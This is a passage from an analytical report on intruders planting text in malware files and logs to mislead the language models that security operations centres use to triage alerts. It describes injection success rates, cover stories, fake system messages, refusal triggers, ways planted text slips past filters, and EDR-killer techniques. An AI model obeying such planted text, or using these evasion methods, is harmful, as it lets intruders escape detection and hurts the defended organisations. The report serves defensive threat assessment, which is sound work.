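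But the figures may also be too low, because most studies use a fixed set of texts, while a capable intruder could keep improving them. Karanjai and colleagues, for example, split their text across several log entries so that a filter checking one entry at a time would not detect the attack. The model combined the pieces, and the attack worked 76.4% of the time. Their combined defenses cut the success rate by about 90%, to 8.4%.

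Human review may catch fewer wrong verdicts than a SOC expects. In *The Weight of Evidence*, a DEF CON poster from Microsoft, Wilson describes tests that changed only one piece of evidence in each trial. Changing one field under an attacker's control could change the agent's verdict, and the agent's reasoning still seemed sound. A reviewer who checks only whether the explanation makes sense would approve the wrong verdict.

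A reasonable guess is that a cover story that reaches a leading model during triage changes the verdict about one time in ten. This estimate is based mainly on Gemini 4, which closed 17% of the remaining attacks when its verdict was final and 8% when the harness let it close only lower-risk alerts, and only when its confidence was high. The chance is close to zero for a plain order. It may well be above one half against a small or old model that writes summaries from a loosely worded prompt.

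### Does planted text give the intruder away?

Fetterman argues that planted text must always be plaintext and that defenders can therefore always detect it. The first claim is nearly right, because text can be compressed inside a file or written in invisible characters, but it must be in a form the model can understand by the time the model reads it. A defender who checks exactly what the harness sends to the model sees the same text.

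The second part is true only in principle, because a filter can process a sentence without detecting the attack in it. *LogJack* tested commercial filters on its 32 texts, and Microsoft's flagged one while Google's flagged none. The filters caught the same texts when Shah submitted them without the surrounding log entries, so ordinary log formatting had hidden them. Pasquini and colleagues' false explanations also consistently got past filters from Microsoft and Meta.

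Some models recognize planted text much better than the filters do. In *LogJack*, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized it in 80% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, compared with 9% for GPT-4o and none for Llama. Recognizing the attack didn't make the agents entirely safe. Sonnet never ran the attacker's command, but in 19% of runs it ran another command that Shah classed as dangerous. Still, recognition alone is a serious failure for an intruder who hopes to stay hidden.

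Plain orders are especially likely to expose the intruder. Check Point's *AI Evasion* reports that when the company ran the Skynet sample through its own analysis system, the model classified the file as malicious and flagged an attempted prompt injection. The standard injections that Pasquini and colleagues tried also failed. In 53.6% of runs, they led the agent to identify malicious activity and propose countermeasures, which left the intruder worse off than if they had planted nothing.

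How much planting the text raises the risk of detection depends on which model reads the evidence. If there is a 15% chance that a model reads the text and an 80% chance that the model recognizes it, planting it adds up to 12 percentage points to the risk, more than twice the 5 points assumed in the illustrative example of when an attempt is worthwhile. For a model like Llama, the added risk is close to zero. The intruder usually doesn't know which model will read the evidence.

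Planted text can also expose an intruder months after the attack, because it stays in logs and malware collections that a defender can search again with a better model or a newly discovered phrase. A spy who wants to stay in a network for a year has to consider every search the defender might run in that time, though a thief who has already left may not care.

Searches for planted text will probably produce more false alarms in files than in logs. Many legitimate programs now use language models and contain instructions for them, so a sentence addressed to a model is much less suspicious in a file than in the log entry for a failed login.

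A cover story is harder to find by searching because it resembles administrators' real notes, but someone can check its claims. If a log entry lists a particular team as having approved the activity and that team has never heard of it, the SOC has better evidence of an intruder than the activity alone.

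## Why bother, if ordinary evasion works?

An intruder who sets off no alert has no reason to mislead the model that reads alerts. Ordinary evasion (avoiding detection without involving a language model) works well enough for many intruders, which probably explains much of why text planted to mislead models is still rare. But intruders can combine the two. Someone who sends out a malicious file can add a comment aimed at the model with almost no effort, however else they hide the file. Planting text is harder for an intruder quietly using a stolen password, who usually can't get it into the logs without drawing attention.

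### Getting in and moving around

An intruder who logs in with a real account and uses administrators' own tools gives detection software little to find. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that intrusions now move through trusted accounts, online business software and cloud systems, where they blend into normal activity. It classified 82% of its detections in 2025 as malware-free. This suggests that many intruders can't target a defensive model through a comment in a malicious file, because they bring no such file. The figure doesn't show that these intruders escape notice, since it covers only intrusions that CrowdStrike detected.

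Intruders have several ways in that don't require persuading a model of anything, though sources disagree about how common stolen credentials are. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the exploitation of software vulnerabilities has overtaken stolen credentials for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's report on data breaches. Underhill (2026), in *2026 Verizon DBIR*, puts exploitation at 31% of cases and credential abuse at 13%. According to Security Point Break (2026), credential abuse fell partly because Verizon now separately counts pretexting, in which an intruder deceives someone with an invented story. SecurityWeek reports similar figures from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, with exploits at 32% and stolen credentials at 9%. But Sophos' *AI Is Compressing Cyberattack Timelines and Targeting Ungoverned AI Identities* (2026) names identity as the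 main way in for ransomware attackers, for the first time in more than three years. The companies see different victims and sort their cases differently.

Criminals can also succeed by being quick. CrowdStrike measures breakout time, the time an intruder takes to get from the first computer to another. In 2025 the average for criminal intrusions was 29 minutes, and the fastest took 27 seconds. The security operations centers in Prophet Security's survey needed about 75 minutes to investigate an alert, or about 50 with AI. So even if an average investigation began immediately and reached the right verdict, it would end after the average intruder had reached another computer.

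Spies more often succeed by working where defenders don't look. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that intruders in Mandiant's cases went undiscovered for a median of 14 days, but 122 days in espionage cases. Some spies work from routers and other network devices that typically can't run EDR software. BRICKSTORM, a backdoor for such devices, has stayed in place for nearly 400 days, while many organisations keep their logs for only 90. A model can't read evidence that nobody collected or kept, so a spy on one of these devices would gain nothing by planting text there.

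Mandiant's cases overstate how well evasion works, because organisations seldom hire outside investigators for an intrusion that their own SOC stopped in the first hour. Defenders are also improving in one respect, as victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of the 2025 cases, up from 43% a year earlier. But intruders' median stay rose from 11 days to 14.

### Turning off the EDR software

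Ransomware gangs can't stay hidden to the end, because encrypting a company's files creates a lot of conspicuous activity. Many of them disable the endpoint detection and response (EDR) software just before they start encrypting. In research published in 2026, ESET tracked almost 90 tools used for this, called EDR killers, and found that practically every ransomware gang, large or small, uses them.

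Most EDR killers rely on a vulnerable driver. A driver is a program that runs with the powers of the operating system's core, usually to control hardware. The intruder first gets administrator rights on a computer and then installs a genuine driver with a known flaw, which Windows accepts because a real company signed it. The EDR killer uses the flaw to shut down security processes that even an administrator normally can't stop. Of the tools ESET tracked, 54 work this way, using 35 drivers between them. Another 15 are legitimate programs that anyone can download, mostly made for removing deeply hidden malware, and seven are simple scripts.

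These tools are cheap. Much of the code is public, and advertised prices range from hundreds to thousands of dollars. If one tool fails, the intruder can try another. The Warlock gang has brought dozens of them to a single intrusion. FINRA's *Cybersecurity Advisory*, a warning to American brokerage firms, describes an attack in which the intruder bypassed the tamper protection on SentinelOne's EDR software, disabled the software and then deployed ransomware.

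A few newer tools need no driver. EDRSilencer cuts the connection between the EDR software and the vendor's servers, and EDR-Freeze makes the software hang. If the defender's language model runs on those servers, EDRSilencer keeps evidence from reaching it, so the intruder doesn't need to mislead it. EDRSilencer would also block any text planted on that computer to mislead the model, so the two methods conflict at this stage of an attack.

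Planted text could still help intruders earlier in an attack. According to ESET, a crew typically already has high privileges and is seconds away from encrypting when it installs the driver. It has to get those privileges while the EDR software is still running, and a wrongly closed alert would be useful then.

### Alerts that nobody acted on

Even when software notices an intruder, the SOC may not respond. In August 2026, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published a comparison of two organisations that its red teams (authorised testers who imitate intruders) had attacked at the same time. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the testers took control of each organisation's domain, the system that manages a network's accounts and computers, and also got into its cloud systems.

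WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) says that the two teams used nearly identical methods, including default passwords and flaws in the Windows service that issues digital certificates. The water utility's SOC isolated affected computers within minutes. The other organisation, which provides government services, didn't know about the intrusion until CISA told it afterwards. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) says that this organisation's SOC had received alerts but largely let the attack continue. SC Media attributes this to a flood of false positives and unclear rules about whom to tell.

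In an earlier CISA exercise, a red team took over an organisation's Windows network and then moved into an outside partner's. The defenders noticed nothing during the whole first phase.

Two organisations are too few to show how often SOCs fail like this, but the comparison supports the objection well. The red team at the government organisation did not need to mislead anyone. At the water utility, the testers eventually took full control although the SOC had noticed them, so an intruder can sometimes succeed even after being noticed.

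The objection would be weaker if the government organisation had a model to read the alerts its staff couldn't get to, because an intruder could no longer rely on alerts going unread.

### The work-averse attacker

Economists and computer scientists have tried to explain why attackers ignore most of the methods open to them. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, start from the cost of developing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. The attacker pays this cost once, and keeping the exploit in use afterwards costs very little. Its income declines slowly as owners patch their machines. The attacker therefore does best to go on using the old exploit until it earns too little, and only then to develop another. The best time to wait is

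T* = (1/δ) × ln[ C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) × Δθ × N ]

- C is the cost of developing the new exploit.
- r is the revenue from each compromised machine.
- N is the number of machines the attacker could target.
- Δθ is the extra share of those machines that the new exploit would open up.
- λ is the rate at which owners patch.
- δ is the attacker's discount rate, which measures how strongly they prefer money now to money later.

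The wait gets longer as development costs rise, and shorter if the new exploit gives access to many more machines. With ordinary discount rates, the model predicts a wait of more than 100 days.

Allodi and colleagues tested this on records of attacks on more than a million computers, which they collected from the security company Symantec in July 2013. A later attack on a computer became more likely to use a different vulnerability than the same one only after about 800 days. In an earlier version of the work, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, Allodi and Massacci (2015) found that an exploit lasts about two years before another replaces it.

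The same reasoning suggests that an intruder whose stolen passwords and vulnerable drivers still work won't spend effort on learning to mislead language models.

But the evidence is old and covers only mass attackers, who go after huge numbers of machines rather than one chosen organisation. The statistical model explains only about 10% of the variation in how many machines were attacked. Allodi and colleagues also concede that attackers may have been slow because few people could write exploits, not because they avoided work. Attackers are much faster now, and Mandiant estimates that they begin exploiting a vulnerability, on average, seven days before a patch exists.

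The bigger problem with the objection is the cost, C, because planting text costs far less than developing an exploit. When C is almost zero, the model no longer predicts that attackers will wait. They may add the new method at any time, even for a small gain. In the one apparent exception in the Symantec data, attackers used two exploits against the same version of Internet Explorer, although the model predicts that one should have been enough. The second was the first with its code rearranged and its variables renamed, so it had cost almost nothing to make. The scripts that copied FRUITSHELL's comment look much more like that second exploit than like a new one.

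### Attacks that never appear

Florêncio and Herley (2013; first released by Microsoft as *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, 2011) asked why most internet users come to no harm even though most ignore security advice. They argued that an attacker who targets a whole population has to make a profit on average. The attacker pays for every attempt, including those that fail, and can't tell in advance which victims are easy.

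One of their examples is using a dog's name as a bank password. Suppose 1% of customers do this, and an attacker can automatically find the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. Only one customer in a million meets all three conditions. If a hundred attackers have the same idea, they all get into the same few accounts and have to share the money.

Attackers sometimes ignore a profitable attack because another is more profitable. Researchers found an elegant way to make a shop's card terminal accept a stolen European card without the right PIN. Florêncio and Herley point out that criminals had little reason to use it, because the same terminals accepted American cards that had no PIN. Similarly, an intruder has little reason to target a company with a capable model if they can choose one whose SOC ignores its alerts.

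Criminals who are good at writing prompts also have more direct ways to profit from that skill. CrowdStrike found that intruders at more than 90 organisations had put malicious prompts into the victims' own AI tools to generate commands for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency. A successful prompt gets these intruders something to sell, while misleading a SOC's model only helps hide a theft that the intruder still has to carry out.

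Florêncio and Herley's percentages are illustrative, not measured. They write about consumers and explicitly exclude businesses and attackers who pursue one particular target. The point about better alternatives still applies to an intruder choosing a victim, but it is weaker when the intruder can use both methods at once.

Herley (2016) argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that if an attack cost nothing, criminals would use it on everyone all the time, and there would be far more spam than there is. By that standard, malware authors can't see planted text as a free extra, since Cisco Talos found only 84 samples containing it in 19 months.

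Ransomware crews took up EDRSilencer and EDR-Freeze within days, while FRUITSHELL's comment spread to just nine known scripts in 15 months. Adding a comment is easier than using either tool, so effort can't be what holds intruders back. A likely reason is that an intruder who runs EDR-Freeze on a test machine can see the EDR software hang, whereas one who adds a comment rarely finds out whether any model read it. The risk that the text will give them away may also put some off.

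### Adding text to ordinary evasion

Planted text helps an intruder only when ordinary evasion has failed, but it can expose one who would otherwise have gone undetected. How much it adds therefore depends on how good the intruder already is at evasion.

Suppose a model reads the evidence for 30% of alerts, and the text changes the verdict in 10% of those cases. The text would then save 3% of the intrusions that ordinary evasion failed to hide. The table applies these estimates to three invented skill levels and counts any exposed intrusion as a failure.

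| Chance that ordinary evasion is enough | What planted text adds to the chance of success | Added risk of exposure that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.3 percentage points | About 0.3% |
| 50% | 1.5 percentage points | 3% |
| 10% | 2.7 percentage points | 27% |

An intruder who is very good at ordinary evasion gains almost nothing from adding the text, and shouldn't add it if it would expose even one in 300 of the intrusions that would otherwise have stayed hidden. An intruder who usually gets caught has little to lose by adding it. Package attackers, whose work defenders inspect every time, therefore have another reason to plant text, while crews who are good at staying hidden have another reason to avoid it.

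Gaslight and GuardBreaker are malicious files, and a file that ends up in a public collection is inspected closely however quietly its operators behave. The state-linked groups that wrote them could therefore have had reason to target defensive language models, even though such groups are often skilled.

### Files: a comment is enough

Text planted in a file mostly supplements ordinary evasion. Text in a comment opens no connection and starts no process, so it gives detection rules nothing new to match while the program runs. ESET describes the planted text as an addition to ordinary evasion, and in other attacks UAC-0099, the group behind GuardBreaker, also checked infected computers for analysis tools. Gaslight is a partial counterexample, because its author may have relied mainly on the fake messages.

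The two methods conflict when the intruder hides the whole file. Developers of commercial EDR killers often use packers, which compress or encrypt a program so that scanners can't recognize it. A packer would also hide a planted sentence, so the developer has to leave that sentence readable and conceal the rest. This is easy in a script, where a comment can sit above a block of scrambled code. In a packed program, a clear English sentence would stand out from the unreadable data around it.

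An intruder can also defeat a file-reading model without including any text addressed to it. ESET suggests several ways, such as an awkwardly structured file that the scanner reads only in part, or a custom file type that only the attacker's own tools can open. These tricks resemble older evasion methods and don't require a suspicious sentence in the file, so some malware authors may prefer them.

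### Telemetry: the price is often noise

Logs are different because an intruder's main aim is usually to leave as little in them as possible. A login with a stolen password gives the intruder almost nowhere to put a cover story. To plant one, the intruder might have to try a false username or send a malformed request, and either could set off the alert that the stolen password was meant to avoid.

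The most common ways in vary a good deal in how much text they let an intruder plant.

| What the intruder does | Room for planted text | Extra noise |
|---|---|---|
| Logs in with a stolen password | Almost none | High, because it takes a separate event |
| Deceives an employee by phone | None in the call itself | High, for the same reason |
| Sends a phishing email | Plenty | Almost none |
| Exploits a public server | Some, in the request that carries the exploit | Little |
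| Runs commands on a computer with EDR | Some, in the names of files and tasks | Little |

The trend in phishing suggests that intruders are less likely to use planted text. Kutscher reports that voice phishing, in which the intruder telephones the victim, was behind 11% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, while email phishing had fallen to 6%. Kutscher attributes this to better automated defenses against malicious email. Intruders facing better email filters have evidently found it easier to telephone victims than to manipulate the filters with planted text.

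The rise of exploits, however, makes planting text more attractive, because the request that attacks a web server can also carry the text without creating another event. This is possible in up to about a third of intrusions, but the true share is smaller because many of the exploited devices are network equipment that records very little.

An intruder who already controls a computer could mislead a defensive model through commands they would have run anyway. Intruders have long given malicious programs the names of ordinary ones, and naming a scheduled task after an approved backup test is a small extension of that practice. The intruder might choose the name to deceive a human analyst, but it could mislead a model just as well.

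### What would change the balance

Planted text will become more useful to intruders if models start to catch attacks that detection rules miss, because intruders who evade the rules will then also have to get past the model. In Canale's simulation of a company, 82 of the 209 attacks raised no alert, and the outcome depended on the model in only 25. If a model also read the events that set off no rule, and recognized half of those 82 attacks, the outcome would depend on it in 66 cases, or 32% instead of 12%.

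Cost is the main reason models don't read every event today. The model in that simulation read at most 0.5% of the day's events, so reading all of them would mean about 200 times as much text, and a large company produces far more events than the simulated one. Prices would have to fall a long way. SOCs could more cheaply let models search the stored logs for anything odd, which would make intruders who set off no alert less safe.

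If a model read every log, intruders could also plant text for it more easily, because they would no longer have to set off an alert to get the text read. But a good model that read the planted text might report an intrusion that no rule had detected.

Faster intrusions may have a similar effect because of how defenders react to them. Criminals who break into a network often pass it on to another group, and Kutscher reports that the median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher therefore advises SOCs to treat even routine malware alerts as urgent. No analyst can respond in 22 seconds, so a SOC that follows this advice will be tempted to let an agent isolate computers without asking. Speed alone is no longer enough against such an agent, and an intruder who can delay it gains much more than one who delays a human investigation.

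Ordinary evasion is also getting easier, thanks to AI agents like those in the criminal lab that Sophos discovered. Vendors will find it hard to stop EDR killers by blocking drivers, since a block can also break legitimate software. ESET cites one case in which attackers produced more than 2,500 validly signed variants of a single vulnerable driver, and another in which Windows still loaded a driver after its certificate had been revoked. As long as these methods keep working, most ransomware crews will have little need to manipulate a defensive model.

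## What do earlier defences suggest about how fast this will spread?

Judging by earlier defences, text planted for language models will probably spread over years rather than months, mostly as simple tricks that malware authors copy from one another. Malware authors learned to evade sandboxes (isolated test machines), and by 2020 about 40% of malware contained some trick against analysis. But they are hardly known to have used the mathematical attacks researchers devised against machine-learning detectors, and padded their files with harmless text instead. Neither case closely matches language models. Planting a sentence takes very little skill, but its author can rarely tell whether it worked, and defenders can notice it more easily than the earlier tricks.

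### Sandboxes

In June 2025, Check Point Research argued that AI tools for examining malware would lead to hundreds of new evasion techniques, as sandboxes had. The company was writing about Skynet, a malware sample that uses both kinds of evasion. Skynet contains text aimed at a language model, and it also checks six places for traces of a virtual machine, including the network card's address and the list of running programs.

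The number of evasion techniques is a poor guide to how much malware uses them. In *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*, Maffia, Nisi and colleagues (2021) measured actual use by running 183,340 Windows programs, about 95% of them malicious, on a system that recognised 53 techniques and could feed the malware false answers so that it kept running. In yearly sets of 20,000 malicious files, the share using at least one technique was 32.0% in both 2016 and 2017, 29.8% in 2018, 35.8% in 2019 and 40.4% in 2020.

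Galloro, Polino and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematical and longitudinal study of evasive behaviors in windows malware*, examined 45,375 samples from 2010 to 2019 and catalogued 92 evasion techniques. Evasive malware became only 12% more common over the decade, although malware authors considerably changed which techniques they used.

Both studies mostly describe evasion after it had become common, whereas planted text is at a much earlier stage. The evidence on how sandbox evasion first spread is poor. Maffia and colleagues list earlier estimates of how much malware avoids virtual machines, which range from 4% in 2008 to 81% in 2012, and they blame small samples and unclear methods for such disagreements. A 2009 study may be the closest match to the present. It found tricks written for one sandbox, Anubis, in 0.03% of 901,294 samples, or about 270 files. Later researchers reported that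 about a quarter of their samples tried to evade Anubis, but they may have counted general tricks as well, so the two figures don't show how much evasion grew.

At least half of the evasive files that Maffia and colleagues found used just one technique, so hundreds of techniques could exist even if most malware used none of them. The lists of 53 and 92 techniques are also shorter than Check Point's "hundreds", though the count depends on how finely researchers divide the techniques.

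Much of the spread of evasive malware came from copying. Published descriptions let people with little expertise add sophisticated evasion to their malware, and a public toolkit called Al-Khaser contains working examples. FRUITSHELL's comment has also spread through copying. Among the most capable groups, those that pursue chosen targets, 29.6% of malware was evasive, slightly less than the share for ordinary malware in most years.

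Some of the tricks later went out of use. In 2016 and 2017, the most common technique was to check the network card's address for signs of VirtualBox, a program for running virtual machines. By 2020, this check was no longer among the 20 most common. Maffia and colleagues suggest that companies had moved so many servers onto virtual machines that malware which avoided them would miss real victims. The spread of language models should instead make planted text more common, because each company that adopts one gives intruders another reason to plant it.

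Sandbox evasion in a broader sense may be growing again. According to eSecurity Planet's *Picus Red Report 2026 Shows Attackers Favor Stealth Over Disruption*, use of the technique rose sharply in 2025, making it the fourth most common in the malware that the security company Picus analysed.

### Did criminals attack machine-learning detectors?

Before language models, many security products used machine-learning detectors, which learn from examples to score how malicious a file or web page looks. Researchers showed that someone with a copy of a detector could calculate its gradient, which measures how the score responds to each small change in the input, and then make the changes that lowered the score most.

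Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, asked whether criminals do this. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, and found no case. They also obtained data from a company that runs a commercial detector of phishing pages. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 pages, so experts sorted them by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found decades-old tricks.

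"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" acknowledges that it can't yet prove the claim in its title. Its phishing data includes only the 9,000 pages that left the detector unsure. A page from an attacker who had used gradients skilfully would have got a confident "harmless" score, so it would not have been included.

Their explanation is mainly that attackers choose whichever method gets them what they want with the least effort, and using what they already know can take less effort than computing an attack. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing. The third-placed team submitted a solution first and the winners last, so an attacker short of time might have preferred the third-placed team's method despite its extra queries.

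Attackers also rarely face a model on its own. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam filter, which has several layers. The early layers stop bulk attempts, and few messages reach the last one, where deep learning is most useful. Because the filter's decision is delayed and draws on several layers, a spammer can't easily tell how the model classified a message. An intruder who plants text in a SOC's logs has much the same problem.

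*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has used gradients to evade intrusion detection. It cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others, so the paper is only weak evidence that this is still true.

### The Cylance bypass

Cylance sold an antivirus product whose neural network scored each file from −1,000, the most malicious, to +1,000. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) explains how researchers at Skylight Cyber defeated it. They took the software apart and found that it measured about 7,000 features of a file, many of which depended only on the text inside. It also treated a short list of programs as exceptions, including an online game. The researchers guessed that the game's text might raise a file's score, so they bought the game, extracted its text and added it to the end of a password-stealing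 tool. The tool's score rose from −852 to +999. The same method worked on all ten of the top malicious programs of May 2019 and on nearly 90% of a larger sample of 384.

According to CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), Cylance learned of the bypass on July 18, the day it became public, and sent out a fix on July 21. In Cylance's own tests, the bypass worked 50% of the time. The center warned that even unsophisticated attackers could use it on any program they had, and that even after the fix, attackers could almost certainly manipulate other features of the neural network. On September 7, Skylight published the exact text used in the bypass, which came from the game Rocket League, and reported that it still worked on Cylance's home edition.

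Criminals now had a freely available method for evading a well-known product, but there appears to be no public report of any of them using it. They were already doing something similar. Trend Micro's *Trickbot, Emotet Use Text About Trump to Evade Detection* describes early 2020 samples from two widespread families of banking malware, whose developers had copied passages from news articles about Donald Trump into the files' descriptions. Vitali Kremez, one of the researchers who found the TrickBot samples, said the text was there to get past machine-learning detectors.

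These malware developers probably didn't get the idea from Skylight. Malware is commonly disguised with tools called crypters before it is sent out, and BleepingComputer reports that crypters often add harmless text from books or news articles. SC Magazine's *Coronavirus news being used to sneak malware past AV programs* describes the practice as already "not new" and its overall effectiveness as unknown. The developers still kept using it and changed the text with the news, from Trump's impeachment to the pandemic. Someone later put a CNN article about protests in Kenosha, Wisconsin, into a TrickBot attachment, but Zix's *Text of Kenosha Protests Article Used for Word Stuffing in TrickBot Attachment* reports that this did not fool the email filters Zix sells.

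SonicWall's *Novel Malicious code evasion method for AI/ML based detection* describes other criminals who hid a malicious remote-control tool called Remcos inside the code of TightVNC, a legitimate free program, apparently so that most of the file would look familiar to a detector. As with the news text, the attackers didn't need a copy of the detector or any mathematics.

### Where the comparisons fail

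| | Evading sandboxes | Evading machine-learning detectors | Misleading language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill needed | Little, once someone has published the code | A lot for gradients, little for padding | Almost none for a comment, more for a convincing cover story |
| Whether the author can test it | Yes, on any virtual machine | Only with access to the product | Partly, because public models are available but the defender's harness isn't |
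| Reach of one trick | Many sandboxes, because they run on the same few virtual-machine products | Often one product | Possibly many products, though results vary by model and harness |
| Defender's quickest response | Give the malware false answers | Patch or retrain the detector | Search for known phrases, or change the harness |

Gradient attacks require expertise and a copy of the detector, but anyone can write a sentence aimed at a language model. The lack of real gradient attacks is therefore poor evidence that criminals won't target language models. Padding with news text is a better comparison, because it is also easy and attackers kept using it without clear evidence that it worked.

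The nearest equivalent of a gradient attack is text that software has tuned against a model, such as the output of the attacker that Yin and colleagues trained. The precedent suggests that such text will stay rare in real intrusions. But this prediction is less certain than it would have been in 2022, because AI agents can now do much of the work, as they did for the criminals behind the lab that Sophos discovered.

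The comparison with sandbox evasion probably makes planted text look more attractive to attackers than it is. A program can check for a virtual machine and stay inactive if it finds one, but a planted comment can't detect whether an AI is reading it and remains in the file for everyone to see. Planted text is also more incriminating, because a sentence that tells an AI a file is safe has far fewer innocent uses than a sandbox check. Maffia and colleagues found evasive techniques in 8.4% of the harmless programs they ran, even after excluding four techniques that programs mostly use for innocent reasons, so a defender can't treat a file as malicious just because it uses such a technique.

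The comparison with sandboxes is more convincing if vendors share language models, as they probably do. A check for VirtualBox or VMware works on every sandbox that uses those products, which may be why tricks aimed only at Anubis were so rare in 2009. Skylight's text, by contrast, exploited a bias in Cylance's own network. Shared language models would give intruders a similar reason to write text for any AI reader instead of one vendor's product, although transfer tests suggest that such text will often fail.

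Defenders can respond even faster than Cylance did, since a SOC can search for a known sentence or change its harness within a day. Cisco Talos points out that a SOC can't temporarily lift a leading provider's safeguards, so defenders have less control over refusals. Text that triggers a refusal may stay useful to intruders for longer than text that gives a false assurance, unless a second model can take over.

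### Timing and form

Check Point's article also gives a good reason not to expect a rapid rise. It calls malware writing a "conservative craft", in which authors rely on old leaked code and don't change what works. Many features that would frustrate analysts are technically possible, but nobody has bothered to write them, or they appeared in one malware family and then disappeared. The sandbox figures fit this description. The share of evasive malware rose by about two percentage points a year between 2016 and 2020, although the techniques were public and easy to copy.

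If planted text follows the same course, only a small minority of malware will contain it for several years. Most of the text will be short, generic and copied, and only a few malware authors will write anything elaborate.

The record so far mostly fits the pattern of earlier defences. Planted text is still rare in malware, and several malware writers copied FRUITSHELL's comment. Later refusal tricks, such as the code comment that ESET found, are hardly more complicated than that one. Gaslight is the main exception, though Fetterman also sees simple techniques developing into more advanced ones. No known sample contains text that software has evidently tuned against a model.

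About a year and a half after Check Point's forecast, the known cases use perhaps half a dozen distinct tricks, such as false assurances, forbidden topics, fake errors and repeated filler, which is far fewer than hundreds. But the pace may have picked up in 2026. *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on Hades on June 12, and *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on Gaslight on June 24. Some of the apparent increase may come from researchers looking harder.

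Unit 42 found little AI-related malware on protected computers, but the records it searched end in June 2025, so they can't show whether adoption rose in 2026.

Crypters could make the spread much more sudden than the sandbox figures suggest. Some already add news text to files. If a popular one began adding a planted sentence to every file, thousands of samples could contain it within weeks, and most of the criminals sending them out would never have decided to target a language model.

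## Why do some call the threat overhyped and others underestimated?

The two sides mostly cite different evidence. People who expect intruders to target defensive language models more often cite the attempts so far and the models' growing use. People who warn against overstating the threat cite how little AI-related malware reaches real victims, but most of them are writing about criminals who use AI, which is a different subject. No prominent security researcher or company appears to argue that planted text can't work or that intruders won't bother with it.

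### Who expects more attempts

In its analysis of Gaslight, the Mac backdoor with 38 fake system messages, SentinelLABS told defenders to expect more such malware as analysts come to use language models routinely. ESET reasons from a general rule that attackers go after any technology that could affect their chances of success. The rule fits ransomware gangs well, since they use tools to disable EDR software. It fits less well with machine-learning detectors, which criminals tried to evade by padding their files with news text, because few are known to have used the more powerful mathematical attacks. The rule is a good reason to expect some attempts, but it isn't enough to predict how many or how soon.

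*The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, by the security company JFrog, suggests that attackers plant text for language models because the models are good at catching malware. It describes a malicious file that decodes a huge scrambled string and runs the result in a single line. A language model is good at flagging code like this even when it can't decode the string, so the attacker opened the file with a plain English prompt for whatever model read it next. If JFrog is right about the motive, better models will give attackers more reason to do this.

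The best support for the view that the threat is underestimated comes from Cloudflare, which saw attempts against its own model. Its researchers found scripts in March 2026 that tried to manipulate the company's detection systems, according to its *Threat report* (2026). The scripts were written for Workers, a service that runs customers' code on Cloudflare's servers. Anyone who uploads a malicious script there can expect Cloudflare to scan it, so these attempts were closer to targeting a particular defender than to addressing any AI that might read the code. Cloudflare took the attempts seriously enough to add similar text, headed "Notice to AI", to scripts it already knew were malicious and measure how several models reacted.

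Researchers who test SOC agents are often counted among those who think the threat is underestimated, but their claim is narrower. Pandey and Bhujang conclude that a SOC's model should treat raw logs as hostile input. Their conclusion is about what an intruder could do, and it would be sound advice even if no intruder had tried.

### Who urges caution

Recorded Future rates AI malware on five levels, from experiments up to campaigns that run without human oversight. It reviewed cases up to November 2025 and placed nearly all of them on the lowest three levels, with AI mainly helping attackers do familiar things faster. Recorded Future also criticises four announcements of "first-ever" AI attacks between July and November 2025, several of which other researchers dismissed as academic or underwhelming. One of the four, the PromptLock ransomware, turned out to be a prototype for an academic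 paper.

FRUITSHELL, the script with the comment about prime numbers, is the only case in the review that involves a defender's model. Recorded Future puts it on level two, which is an odd fit because the company defines AI malware as software whose development or behavior depends on a language model, and FRUITSHELL would run just as well without one. The five levels measure how skilfully attackers use AI, so they are little help in judging how often attackers try to mislead a defender's AI.

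Other sceptics also don't directly address attacks on defensive models. In Expel's *AI malware*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins dismisses WormGPT, a chatbot that criminals advertised, as nearly useless, but WormGPT is a tool for attackers. A post by the blogger chasepd, "prompt injection is overrated", is more relevant. It argues that security professionals exaggerate the severity of prompt injection partly because many are still learning how the models work, but it discusses prompt injection in general, not in security operations centres (SOCs).

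A more relevant caution comes from a write-up of the Hades packages that Schneier quotes. According to the write-up, older methods, such as searching for known patterns and watching what a program does, still detect these files, though the planted text is a practical trick against a system that asks a language model first. This is a view about how to build a SOC, and ESET would probably agree, since it advises defenders never to let one model decide alone that code is safe.

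### Talos in the middle

Cisco Talos agrees with parts of both views. Fetterman says planted text is easy to add but works inconsistently, and thinks attackers are right to assume that AI tools will read their files. Fetterman advises keeping those tools but building them to treat text inside a sample only as evidence.

Cadieux (2026) sounds more worried in *Making sure the checks get printed*, a newsletter that summarises the same research. Cadieux describes a growing trend that has reached malware of every level of sophistication. One of the four families, MANTLEMAZE, also uses vulnerable drivers to disable EDR software. Some malware authors have moved from simple comments to "template spraying", which is meant to trick specific language models.

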